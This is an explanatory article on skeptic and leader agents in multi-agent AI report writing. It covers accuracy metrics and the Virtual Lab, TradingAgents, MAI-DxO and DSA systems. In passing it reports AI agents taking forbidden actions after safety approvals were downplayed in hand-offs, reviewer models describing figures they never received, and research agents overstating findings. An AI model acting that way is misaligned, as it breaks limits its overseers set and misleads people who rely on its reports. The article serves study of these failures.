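# Skeptic and leader agents in AI report writing: does adversarial review make the analysis more accurate?

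## The roles in a report pipeline and how accuracy is measured

In AI report writing, adversarial review divides the work among several language-model agents. One or more agents draft a report, a skeptic searches the draft for errors, risks and weak evidence, and a leader reads the draft and the criticism and writes the final text. Many papers call the skeptic a "critic" or "reviewer" and the leader a "synthesiser" or "aggregator". The arrangement copies an old practice among editors and auditors, who assume that a second reader told to find fault will notice what the author missed. However, the skeptic may object to something true, and the leader may drop something important.

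A language model is a program that receives text and generates a continuation. An agent is a program that leaves some or all of its decisions to such a model, and the text it sends to the model is the prompt. *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (Peleg Pelc, Kaminka and Goldberg, 2026) uses "context" for the choice and arrangement of information in the prompt, as distinct from the exact wording of the instructions. Each call to a model is independent of the others, so whatever the skeptic or the leader needs from earlier work has to be in its context.

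The hand-off is the text that one agent passes to the next. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives designers three options for it. Passing the full history loses nothing, but it uses many tokens and soon reaches the model's input limit. A summary uses few tokens but may drop important details. Passing only relevant excerpts depends on a search step to find the right ones. The test scenarios in *Facts Without Rules* (2026) include an agent that drafts a report directly from an earlier exchange, and a stricter design in which the next agent reads only a summary. In the stricter design, a fact missing from the summary is unavailable to every later agent unless one of them finds it again.

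### One report from draft to final text

Suppose a firm that makes household water filters wants to know whether to enter the Portuguese market. (The firm and all the figures are invented.) Two drafting agents search the web and write a joint draft with these statements in it:

- The market grew 9% last year. The source gives 9% over three years, so this is wrong.
- Certification takes three months. The source adds six months of laboratory tests before that, so this is wrong too.
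- The largest rival has 30% of sales, which is right.
- In a survey of Lisbon and Porto, 60% of households would consider buying a filter. This is also right.
- A proposed regulation would ban the resin in the firm's filters. Only one of the two drafting agents found this, and it is right.

| Step | What the agent receives | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | The firm's question and search results | A draft with citations |
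| Review | The question and the draft, sometimes the sources | A list of objections |
| Revision | The draft and the objections | A changed draft |
| Synthesis | The changed draft and the objections, with a length limit | The final report |

The skeptic correctly points out that the growth figure covers three years. It also disputes the rival's 30% share because a trade article gives 22%, but this objection is mistaken because the article is older than the draft's source. It doesn't mention certification. The drafting agent accepts both objections and changes both numbers. The leader, short of space, then writes that 60% of Portuguese households would consider buying a filter. It leaves out the regulation, which one agent mentioned but none discussed, and recommends entry.

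### Four outcomes of review

This example shows all four things that can happen to a statement under review. Review corrected the error in the growth rate but left the one in the certification time. It made a correct claim about the rival's share less accurate. The report also lost a caveat, that the survey covered two cities, and a minority finding about the regulation.

Two rates measure how review changes the accuracy of claims. The repair rate is the share of initially wrong claims that are right after review, and the harm rate is the share of initially right claims that are wrong after review. Neither rate counts the sentence about the regulation, because the leader cut it, so there is no claim to check.

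A finding can also be kept but weakened. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a reviewer agent that flags a missing security approval for sending a document. The hand-off calls the approval a formality, and the next agent acknowledges the gap but asks for the document to be sent anyway. In the water-filter example, the equivalent would be a line advising the firm to "monitor regulatory developments". Sun and colleagues also found that a good final result can hide this kind of loss. When they replayed a fixed set of mostly damaged hand-offs, the final agent chose a forbidden action 85.2% of the time. A prompt telling it to check for authorisation cut that to 1.6%, yet 95.3% of the hand-offs were as damaged as before.

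### Two hundred claims, twenty of them wrong

A full report on the water-filter question would contain many more than five statements. Let it have 200 claims, of which 20 are wrong and 180 right, so that accuracy stands at 90%. With repair rate $r$ and harm rate $h$, the number of wrong claims after review is

$$E = 20(1 - r) + 180h.$$

Suppose a draft has 200 claims, 20 of them wrong, and the review corrects 9 of the wrong claims but introduces errors into 9 of the right ones. Accuracy is 90% both before and after, so a manager comparing the two scores would think the review had done nothing, even though it changed 18 claims and 9 of the remaining errors are new.

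The two changes most likely to lead the firm into a bad decision barely affect the accuracy score. If the leader deletes the true claim about the resin ban and changes nothing else, 179 of 199 claims are right, and accuracy falls from 90% to 89.95%. Presenting the two-city survey as national makes at most one claim wrong, which lowers accuracy by half a percentage point.

Scores that average several qualities have the same weakness. The benchmark that Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) examine in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* scores each report by the mean of four numbers: coverage of necessary points, relevance, and two measures of citation quality. If review raises both citation measures by 8 points and lowers coverage by 16, the mean stays the same.

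An error rate of 10%, or 20 errors in 200, is a round number used for easy arithmetic. It is probably too high for a strong model summarising documents it has been given, and perhaps not too high for open web research. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (Luo, Gong and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest real figures. In that study, four agents (Codex on GPT-5.5, Claude Code on Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and qwen3.8-flash) wrote 1,440 memos in June and August 2026, with 48 to 63 claims per memo on average. Official filings directly contradicted only 1.2 to 1.8% of the claims, but that is a strict definition of error. The filings fully supported just 37 to 47% of claims, and most of the rest were neither fully supported nor directly contradicted.

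In the same study, fewer than one claim in fifty was contradicted, but 37 to 41% of the memos contained at least one such claim, and a reader had no way to tell which one it was. If each claim had an independent probability $p$ of being wrong, a report of $n$ claims would contain at least one error with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. This formula gives about 68% for the Codex memos, but the observed share was only 37% because the errors clustered. Codex memos with any contradicted claim had three on average. Clustering lowers the share of reports with an error, but that share rises with report length. With 200 claims per report and an error rate of 1.5%, 95% of reports would contain at least one error if errors were independent.

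### Rubric coverage

Nobody has a list of the true and false claims in a new report, so researchers use indirect measures of accuracy. The formulas for coverage and citations below follow *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how research agents revise their reports.

A rubric is a list of points that a good report on a given question should satisfy. A judge model, meaning a language model that scores texts, gives each point $i$ a score $s_i$ of 0 (absent), 0.5 (partly there) or 1 (fully there), and each point has a weight $w_i$ for its importance:

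$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

If the rubric for the water-filter report has ten equally weighted items and one is regulatory risk, omitting the resin ban lowers coverage by 10 percentage points. If the rubric's writers had not heard of the ban and asked only about topics such as market size, growth and competitors, the same omission would not lower coverage. Coverage therefore depends on the writers knowing in advance what matters, which is least likely for the surprising findings that a minority of agents turn up.

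Coverage also doesn't establish that a report is true. A report can earn full marks on a rubric point such as "gives the time needed for certification" whether it says three months or nine. Luo and colleagues similarly object that rubric scores in finance measure the quality and completeness of the analysis rather than whether its claims contradict the sources. Because coverage is a net figure, it doesn't change when a revision gains two points and loses two. The break rate measures those losses as the share of points fully or partly covered before revision that score lower after it.

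### Citation faithfulness and claim groundedness

For citations, a model first splits the report into single claims and then compares each with the pages it cites. Let $T$ be the number of all claims, $C$ the number with at least one citation, and $S$ the number that the evidence supports. Then

$$\text{Citation faithfulness} = \frac{S}{C}, \qquad \text{Claim groundedness} = \frac{S}{T}.$$

Suppose that 150 of the 200 claims carry citations and that the cited pages support 120 of them. Faithfulness is 80% and groundedness 60%. Both numbers can rise without the report getting any truer. If the leader strips the citations from 25 of the 30 unsupported claims and leaves the claims in, faithfulness jumps to 96% (120 of 125), while groundedness stays at 60%. If it deletes the 50 uncited claims, groundedness goes up to 80%, even if one of those claims was the warning about the resin. (Other papers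 have other names for such measures. In the benchmark that Hwang and colleagues study, "citation recall" is the share of claims that their citations fully support, and "citation precision" is the share of citations that support their claim at least partly.)

Support from a source is also different from truth. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of AI investment research, found one report that made a true claim about the price of a corporate takeover but cited a page that never existed. Another cited a real British government page for the end of an investigation into Amazon but gave the wrong date. A faithfulness check catches the wrong date, but it also counts the true claim as a failure and would pass a false claim that a poor source repeats. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) describes this limitation in its own metric, which measures whether the sources an agent chose to cite support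 its claims. An agent can score well on it while citing the wrong sources.

A subtler problem is a citation that supports only part of a claim. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) looked for conclusions that had some real support but were stronger or broader than the cited documents as a whole would justify. One agent collects evidence for a conclusion, a skeptic agent collects evidence that limits or contradicts it, and a judge model then rates the overstatement from 1 to 5. About a quarter of the conclusions from GPT Sol 5.6 with web search scored 3 or more, which the paper treats as materially misleading. For Gemini Deep Research the share was 85 to 93%. The exact levels deserve some caution because the ratings come from a model, but a yes-or-no check of each claim against its citation would miss much of this overstatement. For example,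 a lenient checker will pass the sentence about 60% of Portuguese households because "60%" and "households" both appear in the survey. *DeepFact* (2026), which classifies factual errors in research reports, has separate categories for dropped qualifiers and for general truths drawn from one small study.

Citation measures check the claims a report makes, so they don't count issues it leaves out. *DealsFlow* (Tang, Carson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that screens start-ups for a British investment fund. It includes a skeptic, which can lower a company's scores but not raise them, and its main evaluation used GPT-6 Luna. Two analysts checked 20 of the system's reports. Of 240 cited claims, the sources fully supported 84% and at least partly supported 93%, which makes these good reports by the field's standards. The analysts still found nine material issues that the reports had not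 mentioned, and 14 of the 20 reports needed at least one correction. The study shows that a set of reports can have high citation scores and still miss risks, but with only 20 reports and no rating of how serious the omissions were, it does not establish how often a missing issue would have changed a decision.

### Preference by a judge model

The last common measure skips claims altogether. A judge model reads two reports on the same question, say the draft and the reviewed version, and picks the better one. A careful experimenter shows each pair in both orders. If the judge picks the reviewed version both times in $W$ pairs and the draft both times in $L$ pairs, then

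$$\text{Preference for review} = \frac{W}{W + L},$$

and the pairs on which the verdict changes with the order go into a separate count.

That separate count can be large. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, tested judges on summaries of equal length and found that swapping the order reversed between 24% of verdicts (GPT-OSS-120b) and 53% (DeepSeek-V3.1). The summaries were near-paraphrases of one another, and a draft and its revision are often just as similar. On longer texts, *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports contradictory verdicts from GPT-5.2 on 55.6% of pairs in one dataset. Length also matters. The longer summary won 74% of the decided pairs before Zarei and colleagues equalised length, and 57% afterwards. A revision that answers objections by adding paragraphs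 may therefore win only because it is longer.

Model judges are more accurate when the reports differ more. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) asked models to pick the better of two research reports of similar length. GPT-4.1 chose correctly in 92% of 160 pairs and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 82%. A choice counted as correct if it agreed with rubric scores that other models had produced and people had checked, so the results don't reflect anything the rubrics left out. Comparing reports side by side worked far better than grading them one at a time, where the models mostly gave scores of 80 or 85. Liu and colleagues reviewed 52 wrong verdicts by hand and found that the most common fault was judging by qualities unrelated to the rubric. In some cases the judge overlooked missing or invented references, apparently because the report was dense with figures.

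Judge models handle caveats worst of all. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) made small edits to scientific claims and had people decide which edits changed how far a claim went beyond its evidence. Seven judge models correctly kept their verdict on 94.5% of the harmless edits, but changed it on only 32% of the edits that mattered. They detected when a claim became broader ("Lisbon and Porto" changed to "Portugal") more often than when it became firmer ("may ban" changed to "will ban"). Older judges marked answers down for expressing doubt. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), Llama-3-8B accepted 95% of a set of correct answers when they were worded plainly, but only 48% when a phrase such as "I'm not sure" was added. The larger Llama-3-70B dropped only from 95% to 92%, and human judges went by correctness regardless of phrasing.

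## How existing systems divide work between skeptic and leader

The skeptic's job varies considerably across four published systems, one each for designing proteins, trading shares, diagnosing patients and researching stocks. Only the stock research system produces reports in the ordinary sense, but in all four an agent looks for faults and a leader or procedure decides the outcome. Commercial report tools such as Microsoft's Critique and Perplexity's Model Council have related designs.

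### A critic that advises the leader

*The Virtual Lab* (Swanson et al., 2024) describes a team of AI agents for scientific research. A human researcher gives a problem to the leader, an agent called the principal investigator, which decides what expertise the project needs and creates the other agents. For work on SARS-CoV-2, it created an immunologist, a computational biologist and a machine-learning specialist (Stanford, 2025).

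The agents then hold meetings. The human sets the agenda and the number of rounds, and can add the text of scientific papers or questions that the agents must answer, according to Freethink's *Inside the “Virtual Lab” where AIs and humans collaborate*. Zou's slides, *The Virtual Lab of AI Scientists*, show the order of a team meeting. In each round, the specialists respond to the agenda one after another, the critic comments on their responses, and the principal investigator combines the contributions and asks further questions. After the last round, the principal investigator writes a summary. In an individual meeting, a single agent works on one task, and the critic can also take part.

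The critic therefore sees the whole discussion and can object in every round, but it has little means of checking anything. Scientists who reviewed the preprint on PREreview noted that the agents had no access to real-time data, so an objection had to come from the model's own knowledge or from papers the human supplied. The critic also has no veto, because the principal investigator receives each objection directly but alone decides whether it appears in the summary.

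The agents, which ran on GPT-4o, set up a computational pipeline that produced 92 new nanobodies (small antibody fragments). The commentary *Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants* describes how the agents started from four known nanobodies. Three specialised programs then evaluated mutations, modelled the structures and refined them, and a weighted score ranked the candidates. In laboratory tests, two of the new nanobodies bound better to the recent variants JN.1 or KP.3 and still bound strongly to the spike protein of the original virus. These results are stronger evidence than a score from a judge model, but the critic was only one of many factors behind them. According to the PREreview assessment, humans also had to correct errors, including bugs in running the tools.

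Biohub's *With no need for sleep or food, AI-built 'scientists'* reports that Zou has called the critic "quite essential". The PREreview scientists also thought it helpful, but warned that it could introduce misleading conclusions without oversight. They complained that Swanson and colleagues had not compared the Virtual Lab with a simpler setup, such as ChatGPT alone or the same prompts without the agent structure. Without such a comparison, Zou's remark is the opinion of someone who knows the system well, and it doesn't show how much the critic improved the nanobodies.

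### Opposed researchers and a risk team

*TradingAgents* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) imitates a trading firm and puts skeptics at two stages. Four kinds of analyst agent first write reports on a company's accounts, social media sentiment, news and price patterns. A bullish researcher and a bearish researcher then use these reports to argue for and against buying the stock. A facilitator agent decides how many rounds they debate, picks the side that prevailed and records the result for the next agents.

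A trader agent uses the analysts' reports and the outcome of the debate to decide whether to buy, sell or hold, and writes a report giving its reasons. A risk team with one risk-seeking, one neutral and one conservative member then discusses that decision for several rounds. A fund manager reviews the discussion, decides how to adjust for the risks, and updates the trader's decision and report.

The Virtual Lab's critic looks for errors and may find none, but the bear has to argue against every stock, including the good ones, so somebody has to discount its weaker arguments. The facilitator does this by choosing one side, a form of selection that risks losing minority findings. Suppose the bear is wrong about a stock overall but right that a pending lawsuit could halve the company's profits. If the bull wins the debate, the recorded result favours buying, and the lawsuit affects the decision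 only if the trader or the risk team picks it up from somewhere else. They may be able to, because the system also stores the debate in a shared record.

That shared record is one of the design's better ideas. Xiao and colleagues worried about a "telephone effect", in which details disappear as agents pass long conversations along. Their agents write structured reports into the record and look up what they need, and they converse freely only in the two debates.

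In the test, the system traded large technology stocks on historical data from January to March 2024. It used o1-preview for harder reasoning and GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini for simple tasks. It made 26.6% on Apple, where an investor who bought and held would have lost 5.2%. It made 24.4% on Google, compared with 7.8% for buying and holding, and 23.2% on Amazon, compared with 17.1%. It also beat four mechanical rules that trade on price patterns.

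These returns deserve some suspicion. The test lasted only three months because each prediction took 11 model calls and more than 20 tool calls. The Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to volatility, was 8.2 for Apple. Xiao and colleagues regard anything above 3 as excellent, and they attribute this extreme value to a period with few setbacks for the system. The annual figures are also odd. A gain of 26.6% in three months would compound to about 157% in a year, but the reported annual return is 30.5%. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a benchmarking study which found that some research on financial agents is flawed because it uses short test periods in rising markets. Google and Amazon shares rose during this test, but Apple's fell.

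Even if the returns are right, they don't show that the bear or the risk team contributed to them. Xiao and colleagues call the risk team "pivotal", but their main experiments don't test the system without it or without the bear. None of the comparison strategies uses a language model, so a single model given the same analysts' reports might have done just as well. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (2026) reports that the system's code nevertheless had over 100,000 stars (users' bookmarks) on GitHub in October 2026, and that a decision takes more than four minutes.

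### A challenger inside a panel

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes MAI-DxO, a Microsoft diagnostic system in which one language model plays five doctors, including a skeptic, who discuss a case. The paper's benchmark consists of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The panel starts with a few sentences about the patient, then asks questions or orders tests. Another model, the gatekeeper, has the full case file and reveals a finding only when the panel asks for it. Each test has a price, and the panel has one chance to give a diagnosis.

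Dr. Hypothesis ranks the three most likely diseases and updates their probabilities after each finding. Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests per round to distinguish between them. Dr. Challenger, the skeptic, looks for signs that the panel has become attached to an early idea, points out contradictory evidence and proposes tests that could prove the leading diagnosis wrong. Dr. Stewardship argues for cheaper tests, and Dr. Checklist makes sure that test names are valid and the panel's reasoning is consistent. After their debate, the panel agrees to ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis.

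Dr. Challenger can therefore ask for evidence that nobody on the panel has seen, which the Virtual Lab's critic couldn't do. In report writing, the equivalent would be a skeptic that searches for a source contradicting the draft's main conclusion. But Dr. Challenger has no veto. Only Dr. Stewardship does, and it can refuse expensive tests that would reveal little. Because one model plays every role, Dr. Challenger probably misses most of what Dr. Hypothesis misses. If the model lacks information about a rare disease, none of the five doctors will suggest it.

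The system's best-known results come from a study published in *Science* in October 2026. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system was right on 83% of the very hard journal cases, against 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% against 47%. Without reference materials, physicians scored 22% on the hard cases, according to Park (2026) in iNews24. The system did best with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, according to Sizov (2026) in InternetUA, who also notes that the comparison left out the specialists and teams of doctors who normally handle cases this hard. All the cases were simulations, and Yildirim (2026) writes in *Microsoft Says Its New AI Is More Than Twice as Good* that clinical testing is still to come.

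A comparison with physicians can't isolate the challenger, because a physician differs from the system in nearly every respect. It is more useful to compare the system with the same model under a plain prompt. The 2025 preprint did this for many models, and the results for OpenAI's o3 were:

| Version | Correct diagnoses | Average cost of visits and tests per case |
|---|---|---|
| o3 with a plain prompt | 78.6% | $7,850 |
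| Panel, with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| Panel, no budget limit | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several panels, with another choosing the best diagnosis | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Without a budget limit, the panel got about ten more of the 304 cases right than o3 did alone. That gain wasn't statistically significant, though the cost savings were. Weaker models gained more, and the average improvement across models was 11 percentage points. The *Science* results look similar in this respect. Sizov reports that much of the improvement comes from stronger underlying models and some more from the panel, and Begeek's *DxO* (2026) describes the panel's gains in emergency cases as limited.

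None of this separates Dr. Challenger's effect from that of the other four doctors. All five variants of the panel tested in the preprint include Dr. Challenger. They differ in whether they can order tests, whether they have a budget and whether several panels work in parallel. The accounts of the *Science* study by Sizov and Begeek compare the whole system with physicians and with the underlying models, but mention no run without Dr. Challenger.

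The only direct evidence comes from cases that Nori and colleagues read by hand because the panel and plain o3 had disagreed. They found that the panel often looked for evidence against its current diagnosis and revised it, and they credit both Dr. Hypothesis and Dr. Challenger. But in the one case they describe in detail, the key suggestion came from Dr. Hypothesis. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Plain o3 suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests costing $3,431, and got the diagnosis wrong. Dr. Hypothesis raised the possibility of poisoning in the first round, and the panel asked the patient about hand sanitiser and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

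Because one model plays all the doctors, a researcher could test Dr. Challenger's effect by deleting the role from the instructions and running the benchmark again. Nori and colleagues put the cost of running the model at about $0.15 per case, or roughly $46 for all 304.

### A risk check after the synthesis

DSA is the closest of the four systems to ordinary report writing. It produces research reports on stocks in six markets and has two modes (Zhu and Shi, 2026, *DSA*). By default, one model writes the report from a prepared body of evidence, without a team of agents. The other mode adds a skeptic before and after the leader's synthesis.

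The system first collects prices, company accounts and news, and labels each block of evidence with its condition, such as available, missing, out of date or estimated. The labels matter to a skeptic because, when a news search fails, a model may treat the absence of bad news as good news. A technical agent then studies prices, and an intelligence agent studies news and announcements. A risk agent looks for uncertainty, missing evidence and possible losses. Optional specialists add opinions based on particular trading strategies.

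The software next compiles a summary of where the agents disagree. The leader, called the decision agent, gets this summary $D$ together with the evidence $E$ and the agents' opinions $O$, and reaches a first decision $d_0$. A last step, RiskGuard, takes that decision and the information about risk, $R$, and returns the final one:

$$d_0 = \text{Synthesize}(E, O, D), \qquad d_{\text{final}} = \text{RiskGuard}(d_0, R).$$

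RiskGuard can only make a decision more cautious, by changing "buy" to "hold" or "sell", or "hold" to "sell".

The two additions deal with different failures. The disagreement summary makes it harder for the leader to overlook a lone dissenter, because the dissent arrives as a separate item. But the leader can still read it and dismiss it. RiskGuard acts after the leader has finished, so a serious risk can change the decision even if the leader ignored it. None of the other three systems gives a skeptic that power. (The skeptic in DealsFlow, the start-up screening system, has a similar one-way rule for scores.)

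A one-way check can look better than it is. Suppose the leader recommends buying 40 stocks, of which 30 are good choices and 10 are bad, and RiskGuard changes 8 of the bad recommendations to "hold" but also 8 of the good ones. Of the 24 remaining recommendations, 22 are good, so the share of good recommendations rises from 75% to 92%. But there are still 10 mistakes: two bad purchases and eight missed opportunities. A firm that tracks only the stocks it bought would not notice the missed opportunities. Whether the check improves the results depends on how much worse it is to lose money than to miss a gain.

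Zhu and Shi describe how RiskGuard changes the decision and how the system records the change, but they don't describe a step in which an agent rewrites the report's argument to match. A report could therefore carry a "hold" rating above several paragraphs that argue for buying.

On 26 August 2026, Zhu and Shi ran 1,457 software tests on DSA, and it passed them all. Of these, 87 covered the handling of disagreement, risk and related functions. Such tests can confirm, for instance, that a veto changes "buy" to "hold", but not that the veto was a good idea. Nobody has yet compared the two ways of running DSA on the same stocks, and Zhu and Shi acknowledge that no experiment has isolated the effect of the disagreement summary or the risk check.

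### The choices side by side

| | Virtual Lab | TradingAgents | MAI-DxO | DSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptic | Critic | Bearish researcher, then risk team | Dr. Challenger | Risk agent, then RiskGuard |
| What it sees | The agenda and the discussion so far | Bear: analysts' reports and the bull's arguments. Risk team: the trader's decision and report | All findings so far and the panel's reasoning | Risk agent: evidence for its role. RiskGuard: the first decision and information about risk |
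| Can it search for evidence? | No live data, but the human can supply papers | The analysts search, and the bear reads their reports | Yes, by proposing tests | Agents can use tools, but the paper doesn't list the risk agent's |
| Once or in rounds? | Every round | Both debates run in rounds | Every round | Once before the synthesis and once after |
| Can it block a conclusion? | No | No. The facilitator picks the winning side and the fund manager has the last word | No, but the panel must reach consensus | Yes, RiskGuard can downgrade a decision |
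| Who writes the final text? | Principal investigator | Trader, with changes by the fund manager | The panel jointly | Decision agent |
| Test without the skeptic? | None in the preprint | None in the main experiments | None among the preprint's variants | None |

### Why a system's success does not show that its skeptic helped

All the systems in the table make more model calls than a single model working alone and split the task into steps, and many also have extra tools or data. Any of these differences could produce the improvement, and the skeptic could even be making the results worse by less than the other changes improve them.

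Suppose the water-filter firm tests three versions of its pipeline on 100 questions. A single model gets 70 right. The full pipeline, with two drafting agents, a skeptic and a leader, gets 80. The same pipeline without the skeptic gets 83. The skeptic lowered the score by 3 points because it talked the leader out of more right answers than wrong ones. If the firm ran only the first two versions, it would see a gain of 10 points and might well attribute some of it to the skeptic. The MAI-DxO results compare only a single model with the full system. Xiao and colleagues didn't test TradingAgents against a single model, and the Virtual Lab preprint has no comparison with a simpler set-up either.

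An ablation tests the skeptic's contribution by running the system again without it. Removing the skeptic also removes a round of revision, and the author might have improved the draft by revising it without any objections. A fair test therefore needs a third version in which the author revises alone with the same number of model calls. Other agents may also do some of the skeptic's work when it is removed. Dr. Hypothesis already lowers the probability of a diagnosis when contrary findings come in, so a panel without Dr. Challenger might do almost as well, even if Dr. Challenger's objections were mostly right.

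The effect of a single role may also be too small for these benchmarks to detect. Let $q$ be the share of cases that exactly one of two versions gets right, and $\delta$ the difference in accuracy between them. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about

$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,q}{\delta^2}$$

cases. If the two versions differ in this way on a fifth of cases and the skeptic adds 2 percentage points, that is about 3,900 cases, or 13 times as many as in the MAI-DxO benchmark. The $46 experiment could therefore reveal a large effect of Dr. Challenger, but probably not a small one. Reports have an advantage here because each contains many claims, although claims in the same report tend to be right or wrong together and so count for less than the same number of separate cases.

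How much a skeptic helps may also depend on the model. The MAI-DxO panel helped weak models much more than o3, and most of the tests above used models from 2024 or 2025. A skeptic that catches many of GPT-4o's mistakes may find fewer in a draft by a model from late 2026, while still objecting to parts that are correct.

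## What a skeptic catches, misses and invents

A skeptic is a kind of detector, like a spam filter or a medical test. It goes through a draft and objects to some of the claims, and three rates describe how well it does this:

- Recall is the share of the wrong claims that it objects to.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of the right claims that it objects to.
- Precision is the share of its objections that are right.

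In the five-statement draft about water filters, the skeptic objected to one of the two wrong claims and one of the three right ones. Its recall was 50%, its false-alarm rate 33% and its precision 50%.

### Why a better draft gets worse objections

If a skeptic with 60% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate reviews the longer report, where 20 of the 200 claims are wrong, it will on average object to 12 of the wrong claims and 9 of the 180 right ones. So 12 of its 21 objections will be right. If the same skeptic reviews a better draft, where only 4 of the 200 claims are wrong, it will on average object to 2.4 of the wrong claims and 9.8 of the 196 right ones, so only about 2 of its 12 objections will be right.

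If $\pi$ is the share of claims that are wrong, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false-alarm rate, then

$$\text{Precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

| Wrong claims in 200 | Recall | False-alarm rate | Right objections | Wrong objections | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60% | 5% | 12 | 9 | 57% |
| 10 | 60% | 5% | 6 | 9.5 | 39% |
| 4 | 60% | 5% | 2.4 | 9.8 | 20% |
| 4 | 30% | 5% | 1.2 | 9.8 | 11% |
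| 4 | 60% | 1% | 2.4 | 2 | 55% |

The number of false alarms depends on how many claims are correct, which hardly changes between the two drafts. The number of real catches falls in proportion to the number of errors. At these rates, most objections are mistaken once fewer than about 15 claims in 200 are wrong. The investment memos that Luo and colleagues studied had an error rate well below that, at least by the study's strict definition of error.

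Recall probably falls too, because a stronger author has avoided the obvious mistakes and the remaining ones are harder to spot. The fourth row of the table shows the effect of halving recall. The last row shows that a skeptic can stay useful on a good draft if it rarely objects to anything true. Whether the wrong objections damage the report depends on how the author and leader respond to them, which the repair and harm rates measure.

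### Planted errors

Measuring recall requires knowing where the errors are, and the easiest way to know is to insert them. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) inserted 357 errors into 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The mildest were typos and changes to a number's second decimal place. The worst included percentages that added up to more than 100 and citations that reversed a source's conclusion. Twelve AI reviewers then read the papers. One, Skepthical, is a team of agents that checks numbers by running code, checks equations with algebra software and has to download the cited papers.

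| Reviewer | Astrophysics, all errors found | Astrophysics, citation errors found | Machine learning, all errors found | Machine learning, citation errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one-sentence prompt | 12% | 4% | 11% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one-sentence prompt | 37% | 9% | 44% | 13% |
| GPT-5.5, one-sentence prompt | 61% | 22% | 64% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, detailed prompt | 53% | 21% | 72% | 58% |
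| GPT-5.5, detailed prompt | 61% | 18% | 81% | 58% |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.7 with tools), detailed prompt | 61% | 27% | 73% | 60% |
| Skepthical | 71% | 47% | 77% | 53% |

The choice of model mattered most. Given the same one-sentence request for a referee report, GPT-5.5 found five to six times as many errors as Gemini 3.1 Pro. Skepthical, the team of agents, had the best score in astrophysics, but a single GPT-5.5 call with a shorter version of the detailed prompt found 69% of the errors in astrophysics and 76% in machine learning, rates statistically indistinguishable from Skepthical's.

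A recall of 60% is therefore realistic for good models from the first half of 2026, and it is high by human standards. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a trial at a general medical journal in which 221 reviewers found on average two of eight weaknesses planted in a manuscript, and 16% of the reviewers found none. But planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. Natural errors remain in a draft because the author model didn't detect them, and a skeptic built on a similar model may miss them too.

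Zubeldia and colleagues also ran the reviewers on the original papers and had other models, together with mechanical checks, judge the objections. For most systems, fewer than 10% of objections were clearly false. They call this the false-positive rate, but they divide by the number of objections, so it is closer to one minus precision than to the false-alarm rate above. Skepthical raised 106 objections to the 15 astrophysics papers, of which about three were false. If each paper contains 200 claims, the false-alarm rate is roughly 0.1%, and a skeptic with that rate would remain useful even on a draft with only four errors.

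That figure makes the reviewers look somewhat more accurate than they were. The original papers had mistakes of their own, so many of the objections were right, and the count left out vague or low-confidence objections. Precision also varied by subject. Objections about mathematics were false 30% of the time in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% for general issues such as contradictions between sections.

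### Overbroad claims and trivial objections

A wrong number contradicts something specific, so a skeptic has a good chance of finding it. An overbroad claim is harder to catch, because every word in it may have some support. *ScientistCrew* (2026) compares papers by a team of writing and checking agents with papers by a single agent. People checked five finished papers by hand and found one wrong number among 618 and five errors among 179 claim sentences. One abstract included the claim that mislabelled data "lowers the accuracy of linear classifiers", although the study had tested only one linear model, logistic regression.

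The team's two papers had three such errors in 86 claim sentences, and the single agent's three papers had two in 93. These numbers are too small to rank the systems, and the team wrote its papers before its designers added rules for stating limits. Still, the team generated roughly a hundred times as much text per paper as the single agent did, and its checking had not removed this kind of error. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a similar pattern in agents' reviews of 72 student research projects, where the agents reliably caught technical, code and data problems but missed problems of interpretation and context.

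A skeptic can also invent the evidence for an objection. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested model reviewers on papers with verified errors. The models failed to detect errors, gave inflated scores and described figures they hadn't received. Detection got slightly worse when the researchers supplied the figures.

A skeptic can also raise objections that are true but hardly matter. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) found that GPT reviews of submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, contained a median of 36 concerns, compared with 11 in human reviews. Every GPT concern came with a proposed action, compared with 69% of the human ones, and the AI reviews more often asked for new experiments or analyses. When another conference, AAAI-26, ran AI reviews on about 23,000 papers, authors preferred them to human reviews in most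 categories. But they also listed weak big-picture judgement, nitpicking and excessive verbosity as the AI reviews' main faults, according to *Is AI review better than human review?* (Li, 2026). Precision counts every correct objection equally, so a skeptic can score well by correcting 30 details while missing the resin ban.

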